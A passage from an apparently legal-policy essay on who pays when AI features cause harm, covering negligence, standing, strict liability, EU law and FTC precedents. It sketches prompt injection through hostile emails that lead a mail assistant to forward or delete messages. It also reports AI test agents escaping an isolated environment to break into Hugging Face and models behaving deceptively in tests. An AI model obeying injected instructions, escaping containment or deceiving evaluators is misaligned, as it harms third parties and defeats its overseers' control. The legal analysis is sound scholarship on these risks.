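Meta can also reasonably reply that the rule has little to do with what went wrong. The rule defends against prompt injection, which the attackers don't seem to have needed. On Meta's account, the design also included a reliable check, the comparison of email addresses, which failed because of an ordinary bug. Good programmers often write bugs, and a bug isn't proof of negligence. If the check existed and Meta had tested it sensibly, Meta may have complied with its own rule and been unlucky.

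This reply would probably weaken the claim that Meta ignored a warning about AI. It does much less to show that Meta took reasonable care, and it might even help the other side. A new kind of attack on a language model can surprise a careful firm, but a reset link sent to the wrong person is among the first things anyone would test for in a recovery system, which strengthens the argument that ordinary testing should have caught the bug. Meta would then need to show what tests it ran before the launch and why its monitoring missed the misuse for 44 days. None of that is public, so it is too early to say that Meta was negligent, but the known facts are enough to make it a serious question for a jury.

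### How much must a firm foresee?

In *Dittman*, the employees had to show only that the medical centre should have realised that weak security would give criminals an opportunity, not that anyone could have predicted the particular break-in. Under a related limit in section 34 of the third Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made his conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of a badly made car that stalls on a railway line, where a train driver hits it on purpose out of bad temper. The manufacturer isn't liable, because the risk that a train driver will hit a car on purpose isn't what makes it careless to sell one that stalls.

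Account theft is the main thing that can go wrong with an account-recovery tool, so it is easy to foresee, unlike the murderous driver. Prompt injection through an email is a slightly harder case, because the attack may take a form that nobody has tried before. Yao describes a view on which this doesn't matter, since failures of a general type are foreseeable even when the particular failure isn't. He accepts that this may establish a duty, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the blame among several parties. Foreseeing the general type should be enough to give Ana's mail company a duty, because the company knows that strangers will send hostile messages and that models sometimes follow the instructions in them. Whether it was careless then depends on the precautions available when it launched the assistant. If it had sensibly limited the assistant's powers, a clever new attack could still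 succeed without the company being at fault.

### Blaming the user who had no second login step

Meta could argue that the victims were partly to blame because they ignored its advice to turn on two-factor authentication. In most American states, a jury reduces a careless claimant's damages by her share of the fault. If she lost $200 and was 20% at fault, she gets $160. Many states give her nothing once her share reaches about half.

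*Carroll Towing* is a close parallel. Hand used his formula to judge the victim, the barge's owner, who was claiming damages. The absent bargee hadn't caused the barge to break loose, but if aboard, he could have noticed the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered all the damages for the collision but only two-thirds of those for the sinking. Similarly, users without two-factor authentication didn't cause Meta to send out the links, but a second login step would have kept the intruder out.

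The same formula can test whether users who skipped two-factor authentication were careless. Considering this risk alone, they weren't, because the average user's expected loss was about 1.3 cents on the figures used earlier, which isn't worth even a few minutes of her time. But two-factor authentication also protects against stolen passwords and other attacks, which makes the comparison more favourable to Meta. If an owner had a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing her account in some other way, that expected loss was $10 a year, and skipping the second step starts to look careless. A business that depends on its account probably should have used it, but a teenager with forty followers is harder to blame.

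A user's carelessness doesn't excuse the firm. Under section 19, a defendant must consider the foreseeable misconduct of victims as well as criminals, and Meta knew how many of its users had only a password. It could have withheld the recovery tool from those accounts at first, or enrolled their owners in two-factor authentication before the launch. Modestly reducing some victims' damages seems fair if Meta had told them that two-factor authentication mattered. A large reduction would let Meta choose the weaker default and then blame users for having it.

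### Blaming the AI

A mail company whose assistant forwards Ana's bank statements might say that the assistant acted on its own and that nobody at the company chose to forward them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people around it. The system can't be sued, since it isn't a legal person, and its independence makes it harder to show what any person intended or foresaw. They propose that courts examine the human choices that shaped the system. Its safety architecture, for instance, would be evidence of how much care its makers took.

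Yao summarises AB 316, a California law that the governor approved in October 2025. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself simply by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, so the mail company could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, that its assistant didn't cause the loss, or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 also doesn't create a duty or establish a breach, so Ana would still have to show what the company should have done differently.

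AB 316 would make almost no difference to the Instagram case, because Meta blames conventional code, not the AI tool. The law allows a firm to do this, but it does little to reduce Meta's responsibility, since Meta runs that code too.

### Does the law need a special rule?

Some scholars think ordinary negligence is too weak for harms of this kind. In "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime" (2005), Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig proposed a new ground for suing software makers whose insecure products enable cybercrime. They complained that the makers sold careless work and left customers to bear the losses. This description of the incentives seems accurate, and it fits firms that rush out AI features fairly well.

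Rustad and Koenig's proposed tort of negligent enablement hasn't caught on as law. Goldberg and Zipursky wrote in 2009 that negligent enabling "is not a recognized tort", and they think the phrase hides differences between cases that courts should treat separately. A rule broad enough to reach every careless software maker might also reach a man who co-signed his friend's loan. The new tort may not be needed for the firms discussed here. Unlike a software maker in 2005, which sold a disc and lost control of it, Meta and Ana's mail company still run the services, hold the data and can change the code overnight, which gives a court more familiar reasons to find a duty. The proposal would make more difference to a firm that only supplies the underlying model, because such a firm is further from the victim.

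Andrew Selbst describes a different gap in "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020), which concerns people who rely on AI to make decisions, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system. Negligence law expects such a person to notice when something is wrong, but she may be unable to predict the system's errors or keep up with it. Selbst also points out that AI brings software vulnerabilities into decisions that software didn't previously make, which is what happened with Ana's mailbox. But the difficulty he describes is mainly the user's. It would be unfair to call Ana careless for failing to foresee an injected instruction. Her mail company has a much weaker excuse, because it can test the assistant before launch, limit its powers and monitor what it does.

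The newest proposal is Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard". Under it, a firm would have to meet four requirements when it builds an AI agent:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows how certain it is, and where its information comes from, when someone might rely on its advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted.
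- The firm keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. The first requirement would have prevented this. A court could also inspect the product to check whether a firm met the requirements, without needing an expert to explain how the model works.

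The standard works less well for people who never used the agent. Yao asks where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. On Instagram, the user was the thief, and the tool did what he wanted. If it had described the reset and asked him to confirm, he would have confirmed. The tool needed to establish whether he had any right to the account, which a standard built around cooperation between a user and an agent doesn't naturally require. Yao does count actions that affect third parties as high-risk, so he could fix this by requiring confirmation from the account's owner.

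His fourth requirement, as it stands, would be more useful to these victims. Yao suggests that a court could treat a firm's missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design, or make the firm disprove the claim against it. Some reporters say the Instagram tool changed the address on an account before sending the link. Only Meta is currently in a position to know whether it did, but full records of the conversations would probably settle the question.

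## Who bears the losses now, and who should?

An Instagram user could prove that Meta was careless and still get no money. In the United States, other rules limit who may sue, for which losses and in which forum, so the people whose accounts or data the thief reached bear most of the losses from a breach.

### Why careless firms seldom pay

Federal courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court made standing harder to establish for people whom a firm has merely exposed to a risk. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to lenders and other businesses, but no business saw the alerts in the other 6,332 files. The Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 could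 claim damages for the false alerts. The majority compared the rest to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

By that reasoning, most Instagram users have no claim for the weeks when a stranger could have reset their passwords. A user whose account was broken into has a stronger claim, because reading somebody's private messages resembles a wrong that courts have long recognised. But the claim may depend on what the messages contained. Inside Class Actions (2026), a blog by lawyers who defend companies, reports that courts in website privacy cases still require facts showing the disclosure of "highly offensive" information. Ana's bank statements might qualify, but a list of the bakeries she follows probably wouldn't.

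The economic loss rule generally prevents a person from recovering in negligence for a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. Judges adopted it partly to stop liability from spreading without limit. Without it, a captain who carelessly put a bridge out of use could be liable to every shop on the far side that lost trade. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover their costs from Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain from which thieves had stolen about 2.4 million card numbers. States apply the rule differently. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that it didn't block the claim by the medical centre's employees, because the centre's duty to them existed independently of any contract.

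Another defence of the rule is that people can protect themselves through their contracts. This is weak in Ana's case, because she can't negotiate with her mail company, and it fails in her brother's, because he has no contract with the company.

Ana's contract with the firm may make her position worse. Terms of service often cap the firm's liability at a small sum, such as $100 or whatever the user paid in the past year. Many also require private arbitration and bar users from combining their claims, which the Supreme Court has largely allowed since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). If 20,000 people lose $200 each, a lawyer may take on their combined $4 million claim, but hardly anyone will pursue $200 alone. Courts can strike down grossly unfair terms, and many won't let a firm limit its liability for gross negligence or deliberate harm, but these exceptions do little for victims of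 ordinary carelessness. Ana's brother never agreed to the terms, so he keeps his right to go to court.

Users who are free to sue as a group must still show who belongs to it. Duane Morris, a law firm that also defends companies, describes a case in which the judge refused to allow a class action because identifying whose browsers had a disputed tracking cookie would have required a technical inquiry into each person. Meta knows whose passwords its tool reset, so those victims could avoid this problem, but users of a mail assistant that keeps no record of what it read might not be able to.

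After attackers stole the login tokens of about 29 million Facebook accounts in 2018, a federal judge in California allowed users to bring a class action for better security but not for damages. The users settled in 2021 for security commitments and no money.

A victim of fraud also has to trace her loss to a particular breach. Suppose Ana's details have leaked from four firms, and a thief then takes out a loan in her name. To win against any one firm, she must show that it was more likely than not the source. If the four are equally likely, each has a 25% chance, so she loses against all of them even if the thief must have used one of the four leaks. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court solved a similar problem by letting a woman injured by a drug recover from its makers in proportion to their market shares. Judges have rarely extended that solution to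 other products.

Good evidence can sometimes link a loss to a particular breach. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), a federal appeals court let two customers sue a health insurer over identity thefts that happened ten and fourteen months after thieves took laptops holding its unencrypted records. The court did so partly because both customers said they had always guarded their details carefully. Tracing a loss is much easier when the thief takes the account itself, as on Instagram.

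### *Thele v. Google*

Thomas Thele filed a proposed class action against Google in a California federal court in November 2025. He alleged that Google had once offered Gemini's "Smart features" as opt-in, but switched them on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts on or around 10 October 2025 (National Law Review, *SILENT SWITCH?*, 2025). Users who didn't want Gemini to track their communications had to find the setting and turn it off. Thele said he never turned the setting on and that Google didn't notify him. According to his complaint, the setting still read "When you turn this setting on, you agree", even though Google had turned it on itself.

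The complaint relied on several statutes, including a California law against recording confidential communications without consent. Google denied wrongdoing. It had also rejected viral claims that it trained Gemini on people's Gmail messages, but that is a separate accusation, since an assistant can read a mailbox without its maker using the contents for training. In January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying* (Clough, 2026) reports that the company argued that the plaintiffs, of whom there were by then two, hadn't alleged that it accessed their data or that they suffered any harm.

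Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July. The plaintiffs had listed kinds of information that Gemini "could have" reached, such as financial and medical details, but didn't identify any personal data that it had reached. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, concludes that plaintiffs must say what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Wise mentioned targeted advertisements and personalised suggestions as signs of use that the plaintiffs might have noticed but hadn't. She gave them 21 days to amend their complaint.

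This is difficult for users, because Google knows what Gemini read and they can't demand its records until their case gets past this stage. Google could fairly reply that some uses are visible. For example, a user can describe in her complaint a summary Gemini gave her of a letter from her doctor. But processing in the background leaves nothing for her to see.

Wise also held that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an injunction, a court order to change the feature, because they could remove any future risk by disabling it themselves. So an off switch protects the firm from an injunction even if most users never find it. But people who write to Gmail users can't disable Gemini in the recipient's mailbox, so this part of the ruling wouldn't defeat a claim by someone like Ana's brother, though he would still have to show that Gemini had used his letters.

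MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs' amended complaint accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats, and of turning it on by default while presenting it as opt-in. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling. A second dismissal could end the case. In *Khamooshi v. Politico LLC* (2025), a judge in the same federal district granted a second motion to dismiss for lack of standing and ended the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file it again.

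If Thele establishes standing, his argument about consent may be strong. In June 2026 another federal judge in California let Chrome users pursue wiretapping and privacy claims over Google's data collection because Google hadn't shown at that stage that they had consented, according to Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026).

A newer case may show what happens when users can't turn AI features off. On 1 December 2026, students and parents filed a class action in Texas over what Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* calls compulsory AI in Google's school products. They want a court to make Google disable the features. If the students really can't turn them off, Google can't argue that users have that choice, as it did successfully against Thele's request for an injunction.

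### Should exposure alone count as an injury?

Nobody in *Thele* alleged that a thief had used Gemini. A user who complained only that an assistant had made theft more likely would be even further from showing a concrete injury.

Even so, a good argument for letting her sue is that firms otherwise pay for too little of the harm they cause. Suppose a feature causes $10 million of losses, but victims discover and trace only $1 million. A firm that expects to pay $1 million will skip precautions that would be worth taking against $10 million of harm. A thief can also wait to use stolen data until the deadline for suing has passed. Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argued in "Risk and Anxiety" (2018) that courts should recognise the increased risk and the anxiety that follow a data breach as harms. Pollution law offers a rough precedent, since courts in some American states make polluters pay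 for medical tests on people they have exposed to toxic chemicals, even if no one has fallen ill.

The main objection is to the size of the awards. California's law on recorded communications allows damages of $5,000 per violation. For a million users, that could come to $5 billion, even if each user's expected loss was only a cent or two, as the earlier figures gave for the average Instagram user. Paying people who lost nothing also leaves less money for those who lost a great deal.

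This is a strong objection to damages, but it has little force against injunctions, because a firm ordered to add a missing check pays only for that check, however many people the check protects. Under *TransUnion*, a sufficiently imminent risk can already support a request for an injunction. It would make sense for courts to hear such requests from people who cannot turn a feature off, and to reserve damages for people whose data or accounts an intruder reached. Those damages could include what the victims reasonably spent on protecting themselves afterwards.

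### Negligence, strict liability or leaving the loss with users

Even if every victim could sue and prove her loss, lawmakers would still have to decide who pays when the firm took reasonable care. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss, while strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm its activity causes.

An invented example shows how each rule affects a firm's decision. A mail company expects to earn $200,000 a year from an assistant, after paying for a check that prevents the easy attacks. Harder attacks would still cost users $300,000 a year. Users would also get some benefit from the assistant that they don't pay for.

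| | Users' unpaid benefit is $250,000 | Users' unpaid benefit is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Result for company and users together | Gain of $150,000 | Loss of $50,000 |
| If losses stay with users | Company launches, perhaps without the check | Company launches, perhaps without the check |
| Under negligence | Company launches with the check | Company launches with the check |
| Under strict liability | Company cancels | Company cancels |

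In "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), the economist Steven Shavell explained why negligence can lead a firm to do too much of a harmful activity. A firm that has taken enough care pays for none of the remaining harm, so it ignores that harm when deciding how much of the activity to carry on. Under strict liability, the firm does too little if it pays for all the harm but can't collect all the benefit. Negligence leads to the better result when this uncollected benefit is large, and strict liability when it is small.

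The common complaint that strict liability discourages useful features is therefore strongest for free services. A company that could charge its users another $100,000 would break even and could launch. It could also make the assistant opt-in, exposing only people who valued it. Leaving all losses with users keeps legal costs low but has little else to recommend it, because the company's only reason to buy the check is then to protect its reputation.

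### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, argued for placing a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. Unlike the Hand formula, this approach doesn't require the court to decide whether a particular precaution was worthwhile. The court only has to identify the cheapest cost avoider, who will then weigh the cost of the precaution against the cost of the accidents because that party pays for both.

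The attacker could prevent the loss simply by not attacking. But liability affects only people whom victims can find and who can pay, and an anonymous thief on Telegram usually meets neither condition. A rule that makes only the thief pay would in practice leave his victims with the loss.

Users could protect themselves with two-factor authentication. If setup takes five minutes and a user's time is worth $20 an hour, it costs each user about $1.67, or $2.5 billion across 1.5 billion Instagram users. Meta could instead have tested one password reset with somebody else's address. The comparison is a little unfair because two-factor authentication also prevents other thefts, but the gap is enormous. Ana's brother can't protect the letters in her mailbox, however much he spends.

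The developer of the underlying model can sometimes prevent losses most cheaply, because making the model better at ignoring hostile text protects every service that uses it. But the developer doesn't decide whether the assistant can send email or how many years of email it can search. Even a perfect model wouldn't have fixed Instagram's missing address check.

The deployer, then, can prevent most of these losses more cheaply than anyone else. If it were liable for them, Ana would have a claim against one firm and wouldn't need to work out whether the deployer or the developer was at fault. The deployer could still recover part of the cost from the developer by contract, for instance if the developer promises to pay when injected instructions succeed more often than an agreed rate. A small start-up may be unable to bargain with a large developer or to pay its users, which is a reason to make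 the developer liable as well.

### Citron's reservoirs

In "Reservoirs of Danger" (2007), eleven years before her article with Solove, Citron argued for strict liability for firms that hold personal data. Her model was *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the English case in which a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage when it does. Citron compared large databases of sensitive information to reservoirs. She thought negligence would work poorly because threats change too quickly for anyone to say how much security is enough, and some leaks will happen even when the firm takes care. The firm profits from the data and is better able than the people in the database to prevent leaks and spread their cost.

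AI features strengthen her argument about uncertainty. The success rate of attacks varies so much with the task and the attacker that a jury would struggle to say how much resistance a reasonable mail company should have required.

English judges later made an exception to *Rylands* for an escape caused by a stranger whom the owner couldn't control. Nearly every data theft involves such a stranger. Citron's supporters can answer that theft is the main danger in keeping a database, whereas a reservoir holds nothing thieves want. That is a good reason to drop the exception for data, but doing so takes her proposal beyond the precedent.

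Critics also worry that insurers couldn't cover the losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the total will rarely be much above $20 million. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all together, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it now has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion, and few insurers would take on that risk cheaply.

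But users would face the same $1 billion loss under any other rule, and they are even less able to insure against it. A better response is to cap each firm's liability and have the industry or the state cover the rest. The United States has done something similar for nuclear power since 1957. A cap weakens a firm's incentive to prevent the worst events, so it should be high.

### Compensation in the European Union

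The EU is about to apply strict liability to software, though only for certain losses. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because one private party generally can't enforce a directive against another until national law implements it.

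A victim will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even if people use it only over the internet, so Ana's assistant could qualify. A maker is no less liable because a hacker exploited the defect, and it can't exclude its liability in the terms of service. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it when the victim shows that it is likely. Any of these rules would help an American victim.

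The new rules cover only some kinds of loss. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Fraud losses and invasions of privacy don't count on their own. If a hostile email made the assistant delete the brother's letters, Ana could claim for them unless she could restore them for free. She normally couldn't claim if the assistant forwarded them to a stranger instead. The rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, though a substantial later change could bring an older assistant under them.

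For leaked data, Europeans have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Anyone who suffers damage because a firm broke that law can seek compensation, including for non-financial harm. Ana's brother wouldn't need a contract with her mail company to bring a claim.

The leading case on hacking began in 2019, when hackers published data from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency on more than six million people. One of those people sued the agency for about €510 because she feared that criminals would misuse her data, though she didn't allege that anyone had. In case C-340/21, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that such fear can count as damage if the national court finds it well founded. It also held that a successful hack doesn't by itself show that security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate,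 and it couldn't escape liability merely because criminals had done the hacking.

Even so, European judges don't award compensation for every exposure. In January 2024 the same court considered a case in which a shop had given a customer's papers to the wrong person, who returned them within about half an hour, apparently unread. It held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't enough for compensation. An Instagram user whose account nobody attacked would probably lose in Luxembourg as well as in San Jose.

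Awards are often small, too. In a November 2024 ruling on the mass collection of Facebook users' data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over personal data. At that rate, paying all 20,225 people in Meta's count would cost the company about €2 million, less than half an hour of its recent profit. Victims who had lost money or suffered serious distress could claim more.

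### The suits against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking law and wants an order against further intrusions. It seeks no damages, and Hugging Face isn't a party. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, but state courts set their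 own rules on standing, and California's are more generous to such groups. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct interferes with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI's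 spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's point about cost applies equally to Ana's brother, but the facts differ from those of an AI feature in a mailbox. No outside criminal tricked OpenAI's agents, so the company can't argue that a thief deserves more of the blame. It was testing experimental models, with some safeguards off, and hadn't added anything to a service that Hugging Face's customers used. It was also both developer and deployer, so no second firm could share the loss. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore be of little use in judging a mail company that took reasonable precautions and faced a clever attacker.

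Neither suit would do much to compensate the people whose data the agents reached. Bonta seeks restitution only of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. He also seeks any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court found that each entity committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which would go to public funds.

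## What do regulators already require?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal consumer protection law, can act against a firm before anybody has lost anything. It has brought several cases over software that opened security holes without users' agreement. The European Union has more detailed rules on security and default settings, though one of the most relevant doesn't fully apply until December 2027.

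### The unfairness test

American law bans "unfair" commercial practices, and for decades Congress left the FTC and the courts to define the term. Since 1994 the statute has set three conditions for calling a practice unfair. The practice must be one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" (U.S. Code, 2018), consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it.

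The FTC had already explained its reading of these conditions in a 1980 letter to two senators. Trivial or speculative harms don't count as substantial, and distress alone usually doesn't either. But a small harm to many people can count, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC can therefore act for people who would fail the *TransUnion* test for standing because nothing has happened to them yet.

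The condition about avoiding injury matters most for people who couldn't refuse a feature. The FTC normally relies on consumers to compare products and reject the bad ones. It steps in when a seller creates or "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". In one of its examples, a company's salesmen took furnaces apart and wouldn't reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. Withholding important information is another obstacle. The FTC conceded that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but it doesn't expect them to go to that expense.

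On this reading, users who can't turn the feature off can't avoid the exposure unless they leave the service. Users who could turn it off but have never heard of it are in nearly the same position. The FTC's case would be much weaker if the firm had explained the danger and provided a working off switch.

Ana's brother isn't a customer of her mail company, but he may still be a "consumer" for this purpose. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against a website that sold telephone records, even though the people harmed had never dealt with the site.

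Weighing the benefits is harder. The FTC considers a practice's net effect and the burdens a remedy would impose, including any loss of innovation. A useful assistant could pass the test even though some people can't refuse it. As with negligence, the outcome depends largely on whether the FTC challenges the whole feature or one missing safeguard.

### HTC's preinstalled apps

The phone maker HTC added its own apps to Google's Android system. According to the FTC's 2013 complaint, *In the Matter of HTC America Inc*, buyers didn't choose these apps and couldn't remove them. Android normally required an outside app to get the owner's permission before it could use the microphone, read her location or send texts. HTC's apps already had such permissions and would use them for any other app that asked. For example, the preinstalled voice recorder could give an outside app access to the microphone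 without the owner's permission.

About 18.3 million HTC phones had a flaw of the kind Hardy called a "confused deputy", in which one program gets another to misuse its permissions. The FTC charged HTC with unfair security practices and with deceiving users in its manuals and its error-reporting tool. It argued that a few lines of code to check permissions would have fixed many of the vulnerabilities, and that owners had "little, if any, reason to know their information was at risk". It listed harms that malicious apps could cause, but didn't identify anyone who had suffered them.

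The FTC announced that HTC had to issue patches, set up a security programme and undergo independent assessments every other year for 20 years. A member of the public asked for refunds and a way to uninstall the apps. The FTC replied that it had given his comment "serious consideration" (FTC, 2013), but the final order included neither.

The Instagram recovery tool closely resembles HTC's apps. Both firms added software that owners hadn't chosen, gave it power over their phones or accounts, and left out a routine check on where requests came from. Ana's mail assistant is less similar. HTC could fix its apps with a standard check, but no equivalent check stops a language model from following instructions in a stranger's email, so the FTC would have to argue that the mail company should have limited what the assistant could do.

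### Lenovo's advertising software

In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops with a preinstalled program, Superfish's VisualDiscovery, that showed pop-up advertisements on shopping sites. To do so on secure sites, it placed itself between the browser and every website the owner visited, including banking sites. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, this stopped browsers from warning owners about fake sites. The program also made the laptops easier to attack, because every affected laptop used the same encryption key with the same weak password. More than 750,000 Americans bought laptops with some version of the program.

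Lenovo let users opt out through a small link at the bottom of a pop-up window that appeared once, and it treated anyone who closed the window without clicking the link as having opted in. Opting out stopped the advertisements, but the program continued to intercept users' connections. An AI assistant would have the same fault if its off switch hid the button but left the model processing the user's email.

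The FTC charged Lenovo with one count of deception and two of unfairness. One unfairness count concerned Lenovo's failure to review the security of software made by another company, Superfish. The other concerned preinstalling that software without adequate notice or informed consent, and it is the FTC's most useful precedent for features that people never chose. Lenovo couldn't shift responsibility to Superfish, and a deployer probably couldn't shift it to the firm that built its model.

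Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the charges. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017), it had to get "affirmative express consent" before preinstalling software of this kind. Lenovo had to explain the software separately from the terms of use, and the user then had to take some action to agree. Lenovo also had to provide an effective way to turn off all of the software's operations, and to run an audited security programme for 20 years.

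A similar order would do less for users of AI features than this suggests. Lenovo's order applied only to certain programs that inject advertisements or send personal information to others. It exempted operating systems, software bundled with them, and programs that send data only as reasonably necessary for a function the consumer requests or interacts with. A firm could claim that last exemption for most AI assistants. The order also listed what Lenovo had to disclose when it asked for consent, and the list didn't include security risks. A user could therefore have given valid consent without learning about the kind of danger that had prompted the case.

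### Zoom's hidden web server

Zoom's case is closest to Ana's in that the company changed a product people already had. Apple had made its Safari browser ask users before a link could open another program. In July 2018, a Zoom update secretly installed a small web server on users' Macs to bypass this prompt. According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), the server reached 3.8 million users' computers. It stayed there after they deleted Zoom and could reinstall the program without asking. Apple removed it a year later.

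The FTC said Zoom acted unfairly by bypassing Apple's safeguard without adequate notice or consent and without adding any protection in its place. It also charged Zoom with deception, partly for describing the update as minor bug fixes and partly over unrelated claims about encryption. The bypass saved users one click when they joined a meeting. An assistant that summarises a hundred messages would be harder to condemn because it offers users a larger benefit.

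Under its settlement with the FTC, Zoom had to review new software for security flaws before release, make sure updates didn't weaken other companies' protections, and report breaches to the agency. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two in January 2021. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it contained "no help for affected parties, no money, and no other meaningful accountability". The majority replied that users needed protection quickly and that a court probably wouldn't have granted more. That may well have been true, but it doesn't answer Chopra's point that Zoom kept whatever it had gained.

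### What the settlements leave open

HTC, Lenovo and Zoom all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's charges were right. Two other cases suggest how judges might rule. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel company for careless security after hackers stole guests' card details, and rejected the argument that the hackers' crime excused the company. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an FTC order because it required a company to have reasonable security without specifying what that meant. The FTC's later orders, including Zoom's, are more specific.

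The FTC also generally can't fine a firm for a first unfair practice. It can seek civil penalties if the firm then violates the resulting FTC order, and in 2017 it put the maximum at $40,654 per violation. A mail company with a clean record would therefore risk little more than a settlement like Zoom's.

In 2019 Meta agreed to pay $5 billion over earlier privacy violations and accepted an FTC order that also covers Instagram. Under the order, Meta must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launching it. If its review of the recovery tool was inadequate, the FTC could seek penalties without first having to win an unfairness case. The review isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta complied.

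### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC's current investigation of AI companies began in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

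On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the FTC didn't name them.

The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The reporting doesn't mention assistants that firms switched on for existing users, so there is little basis for calling it an investigation of default settings. The documents could still matter to Ana, because the FTC can bring a deception case if a company promises more security in its marketing than it found in its own tests. The FTC doesn't have to weigh the product's benefits in such a case.

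### European privacy law

Besides giving people a right to compensation, the GDPR requires firms to protect personal data. Article 25 requires the firm that decides why and how to use the data to build in protection from the start. By default, the firm may process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose of the processing". Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It lists regular testing among the measures a firm may need.

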